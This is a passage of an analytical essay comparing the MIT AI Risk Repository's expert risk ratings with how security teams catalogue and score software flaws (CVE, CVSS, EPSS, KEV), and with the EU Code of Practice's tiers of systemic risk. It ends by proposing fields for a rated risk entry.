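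Someone who opens only the Repository learns which risks people have proposed but could easily miss the survey, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative doesn't mention it in the page's introduction. On the Priorities page, the Initiative writes that 18 of the 24 domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The page's text doesn't include the paper's warnings that these figures only summarize expert belief and that low ratings for AI welfare don't mean it is unimportant.

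A caption in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, a page of interactive charts, is misleading too. It describes the bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is an average of the experts' probabilities. A reader who trusts the caption would think that about 26 of the 120 raters expected a catastrophe.

Ratings lose more of their context when other people repeat them. Burnham's article for managers, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, lists environmental harm and dangerous capabilities at 12% each. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, but readers would probably assume that all 272 did.

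The MIT team's AI Risk Navigator is a partial remedy. The website groups the project's data by subdomain, so that listed risks, reported incidents and laws appear side by side. In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) call this "co-location rather than synthesis" and leave readers to draw the connections. The expert ratings weren't among the four datasets at the launch in April 2026, two months before the survey came out. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's guidance for AI assistants now includes expert assessments among the things the Navigator connects. Readers who see the ratings on the same page as the entries don't need to know about the separate Priorities page.

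### How security teams list and score software flaws

Computer security has kept its list of flaws separate from its ratings of them for about two decades. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each reported software flaw an identifying number, and other systems attach their own ratings to that number.

| System | Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Which flaw is this? | An identifying number |
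| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | How bad would an attack that used it be? | A score from 0 to 10 |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | How likely are attackers to use it in the next 30 days? | A probability, updated daily |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list (KEV) | Have attackers already used it? | On the list or not |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the KEV list. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which takes in every CVE entry and adds details such as severity scores and affected products.

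A company that finds 500 flaws in its systems can look up each one by its CVE number. It would normally start with any on the KEV list, since attackers are known to use them. For the others, it can use EPSS to estimate the chance of an attack, as EPSS's maintainers recommend, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS*. CVSS helps the company judge what an attack could do. The company then has to add what only it knows, such as whether the affected computer holds patient records. Madden's *Understanding Your Vulnerability Data* describes a decision tree for this step, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which considers the impact on the particular organization.

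*Assessing vulnerability risks*, a guide from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, shows why severity isn't enough to decide which software flaws to fix first. In its example, a scan of a test application found two flaws with a severity of 9.8. One had about a 1% chance of being exploited within 30 days and the other 0.08%. A third had a severity of 7.4 but also a 1% chance. A team that went by severity alone would fix the 9.8 flaw with the 0.08% chance before the 7.4 flaw, although attackers were about 12 times as likely to exploit the 7.4 flaw.

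Attackers use very few of the software flaws that people report. Expert Insights' *Vulnerability Prioritization* reports that 768 were confirmed as exploited in 2024, about 2% of the more than 40,000 published that year. Exploited flaws also vary in severity. Matuz (2022), in *How useful is CVSS Score in CVE triage*, found many in every severity class except "low", which is almost empty.

According to figures from Ray Carney, a research director at the security company Tenable, quoted by ReversingLabs, organizations that prioritized flaws with a severity of 9 or more dealt with fewer than 38% of the flaws that needed attention. Those that prioritized flaws with an EPSS score of 0.8 or more dealt with nearly 93%. If attackers will use 20 of a company's flaws, fixing 38% of them would leave at least 12 open.

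The 93% may make EPSS look better than it is. Tenable sponsored the study, and 0.8 is a very strict cutoff, since most flaws have low EPSS scores. EPSS also uses data about current attacks, according to JupiterOne's *EPSS Exploration Of Exploits*, so some flaws may score high because attacks have already begun. A team that waits for a score of 0.8 could act too late. The case against relying on severity alone doesn't depend on the 93%, though, because Matuz's finding and the low rate of exploitation both support it.

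Knowing that attackers have exploited a flaw reveals little about how often they do so. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of exploited flaws never turned up in more than one in 5,000 organizations, and that fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten.

### Where the comparison with AI risks fails

A CVE number refers to one flaw in particular software, which a patch usually removes, while a subdomain such as "governance failure" is much less specific. The closest AI equivalent of a software flaw is something like a trick that makes one version of a chatbot ignore its safety rules. Researchers could number such tricks, test how well they work and record who uses them.

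Security companies can also observe many, though not all, attacks. EPSS forecasts whether attackers will use each flaw with a CVE number in the next 30 days, so its designers can soon check whether attackers used about a tenth of the flaws that scored 10%. The MIT experts' forecasts cover 24 headings over a five-year period, so in 2030 there will be at most 24 outcomes to compare with them, and people will probably dispute several.

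Marking the AI risk subdomains where harm has already occurred wouldn't be much use, because nearly all of them would be marked. Marking individual entries would be more informative. For example, lawyers have already relied on citations that a chatbot made up, but nobody has yet killed a million people with an AI-designed pathogen. Readers would still have to avoid treating "not yet observed" as "unlikely", particularly for harms that only more capable systems would make possible.

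AI catalogs can still copy this structure. If each entry had a permanent number, anyone could attach a rating to it. Separate columns for likelihood, severity and past occurrence would keep readers from mistaking a high severity for a high risk.

### The EU Code's two tiers

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, gives some risks more weight than others without publishing any probabilities. It names four systemic risks, which Chin lists as cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the Code have to assess all four. They also have to look for other risks their models might pose, but decide for themselves which of those qualify for assessment.

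According to Chin, the characteristics that inform the choice of risks include whether a risk

- is specific to advanced capabilities
- has a significant impact
- develops quickly
- compounds or sets off further harms
- is difficult or impossible to reverse
- is asymmetric, as when a few people can harm very many

An engineered pathogen has all of these characteristics. A biased hiring system has fewer, because it usually causes harm slowly and an employer can stop using it, although the total harm may be large.

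The tiers let regulators require work on weapons risks without first settling whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 0.001%. This is useful for risks whose probability experts can't estimate within a narrow range.

But Chin's list doesn't include likelihood, so an almost impossible harm could have all six characteristics while a probable one might have only two. The tiers share some of the weakness of a severity score. They also don't rank harms within the top tier, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to spend more on preventing cyberattacks or manipulation.

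Another objection is that the criteria favor sudden harms over gradual ones. Chin's own six catastrophic risks include environmental and geopolitical risks, which the Code's four omit. The four also leave out power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, which experts in the MIT survey rated among the highest risks even with mitigations. The experts may be wrong about these risks, but the Code's shorter list isn't evidence of that.

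The best reply is that the Code is for developers. A company can test whether its model helps someone make a weapon, but it can't find out whether AI is concentrating wealth by testing a single model. Chin notes that leading developers already assess their models' capabilities in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behavior, so the choice of risks may partly reflect what companies know how to test. Choosing risks this way is sensible when deciding what to require of companies, but it is a poor way to decide what a government should worry about most.

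Leaving the other risks to the developer's judgment also creates a conflict of interest. A company that finds a fifth systemic risk gives itself more work, so it can save money by not looking for one. An outside body could reduce this problem by publishing its own list of risks to consider, with reasons, and asking companies to explain why they dismiss any of them.

### Stale, disputed and missing ratings

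The three arrangements handle the main difficulties with ratings quite differently.

| Difficulty | MIT project | Software flaws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings go out of date | Experts have to answer again | A program updates EPSS daily; people revise severity scores | The tiers stay the same until someone revises the Code |
| Raters disagree | One panel, mostly shown as averages | Several organizations can score the same flaw | Not visible, since the Code either names a risk or doesn't |
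| Context matters | Vulnerability ratings for 14 sectors | Each organization adds its own circumstances | Each developer assesses its own models |
| A rating is missing | The paper's charts omit AI welfare | NIST labels many unscored flaws "Lowest Priority" | The developer decides whether the risk matters |

EPSS scores can be updated daily because a program can recalculate them from data. No such data exist for most AI risks, so MIT would have to ask its experts again. Even simple facts can go out of date when a project keeps them in two places. The MIT home page still lists 65 source documents, while the Repository's own page lists 74.

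A record that something has happened can also become outdated. According to Vulcan Cyber, attackers last used 5% of the known exploited flaws more than five years ago. A team that treats these older flaws as urgent may neglect newer ones, so it would help to list the date each flaw was last used.

The people who supply ratings can fall behind, as they did at NIST's National Vulnerability Database. According to a US federal watchdog's audit, summarized in Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), a contract for the analysts who add severity scores and other details lapsed in February 2024, leaving the program without enough staff until late November. By the end of 2025, more than 27,000 flaws were waiting for analysis. The watchdog expected over 60,000 new reports in 2026, but Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reports a far higher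 total.

Keeping the list separate from the ratings limited the damage when NIST was short of analysts. CVE kept numbering flaws, and nearly 80% of the reports already came with a score from whoever submitted them. CISA had also been scoring flaws independently. If only NIST had been able to list and rate flaws, the shortage might have stopped both.

In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyze every flaw. It now prioritizes flaws on the KEV list, in software that the federal government uses, and in critical software such as operating systems and web browsers. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) quotes a version of the announcement in which other flaws are labeled "Not Scheduled". In the version that NIST (2026) updated on April 17, the label for other new flaws begins with "Lowest Priority".

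"Not Scheduled" describes NIST's queue, but "Lowest Priority" sounds like a judgment about the flaw. A flaw in software that only private hospitals use could get this label and still be a hospital's most urgent problem. NIST acknowledges that such flaws may have a significant impact on affected systems and that its criteria may miss some important ones. Users can request an analysis by email, but a hospital that reads the label as a low rating won't think to ask.

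The watchdog considered most of NIST's severity scoring unnecessary because others had already done it, and NIST no longer routinely adds a second score. That saves work, but a second score also shows users when raters disagree. If the only score comes from the company that made the flawed software, users have no independent check on it. The MIT list has a similar gap for now, because the only ratings on the project's site come from a panel organized by some of the list's own compilers. Another group could rate the same subdomains, and linking to those ratings too would make the project look more neutral.

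Saeri and colleagues marked where experts agreed for some of their results. They counted the experts as agreeing on an actor's vulnerability or responsibility if more than 60% chose the median rating and at least 90% were within one point of it. By this test, the experts agreed on 81% of the cases where they rated an actor "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable". The team didn't apply the test to severity, because experts had given probabilities for five levels instead of choosing one.

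The team also distinguishes disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Who is exposed to a risk is mostly a factual question that better evidence could settle, while who ought to be responsible for it is mostly a question of values. If a rating mixes the two, readers can't tell whether more research would help.

### What a rated entry should show

The table fills in a minimal record for one subdomain, weapons and cyberattacks, from the MIT survey.

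| Field | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| What the raters judged | People using AI to develop or use weapons, including malware; overlaps with dangerous capabilities |
| Harm | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society |
| Period and safeguards | Late 2025 to late 2030, with no new safeguards |
| Estimate | 21.0% on average (95% interval for the average: 15.1% to 27.5%) |
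| Spread of individual answers | In the public data, but not in the average |
| Raters and funder | 84 specialists who said they knew the subject; Commonwealth Bank of Australia |
| Date and next review | September to November 2025; no date for a repeat |
| Comparison | Unclear whether the estimate covers all harm involving AI or only what AI adds |

The meaning of the 21% is unclear unless the record also states the harm, the period and the safeguards. This estimate combines large financial losses with mass deaths, and a better record would give a separate probability for each.

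The spread of the experts' answers should appear next to the average, because neither the average nor its interval shows whether the experts broadly agreed. A curator could print the range of the middle half of the answers, or a small chart, without changing how anyone collects the data.

To judge possible bias, readers need to know who the raters were and who paid them. Here, the bank reviewed the survey's design, but according to Saeri and colleagues it didn't influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. A review date shows when to stop relying on the number. For AI risks, a review after a year seems reasonable, or sooner after a major incident, because an AI system's abilities can change a lot in a year.

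A risk may have no estimate because nobody has tried to make one, because the scale doesn't fit it, or because the experts' answers are too far apart. The record should give the reason. None of these reasons means that the risk is low. For AI welfare, the reason given should be that the scale doesn't fit, even though experts did give it numbers.

Filling in this record for all 1,725 entries would take a huge amount of work, and many entries don't describe anything that could have a probability. A curator could start with one or two well-defined events in each subdomain, such as a cyberattack that causes $10 billion in losses, and link each rating to the entries it covers. The curator would mark the remaining entries "not rated" and link each one to the nearest rated event.
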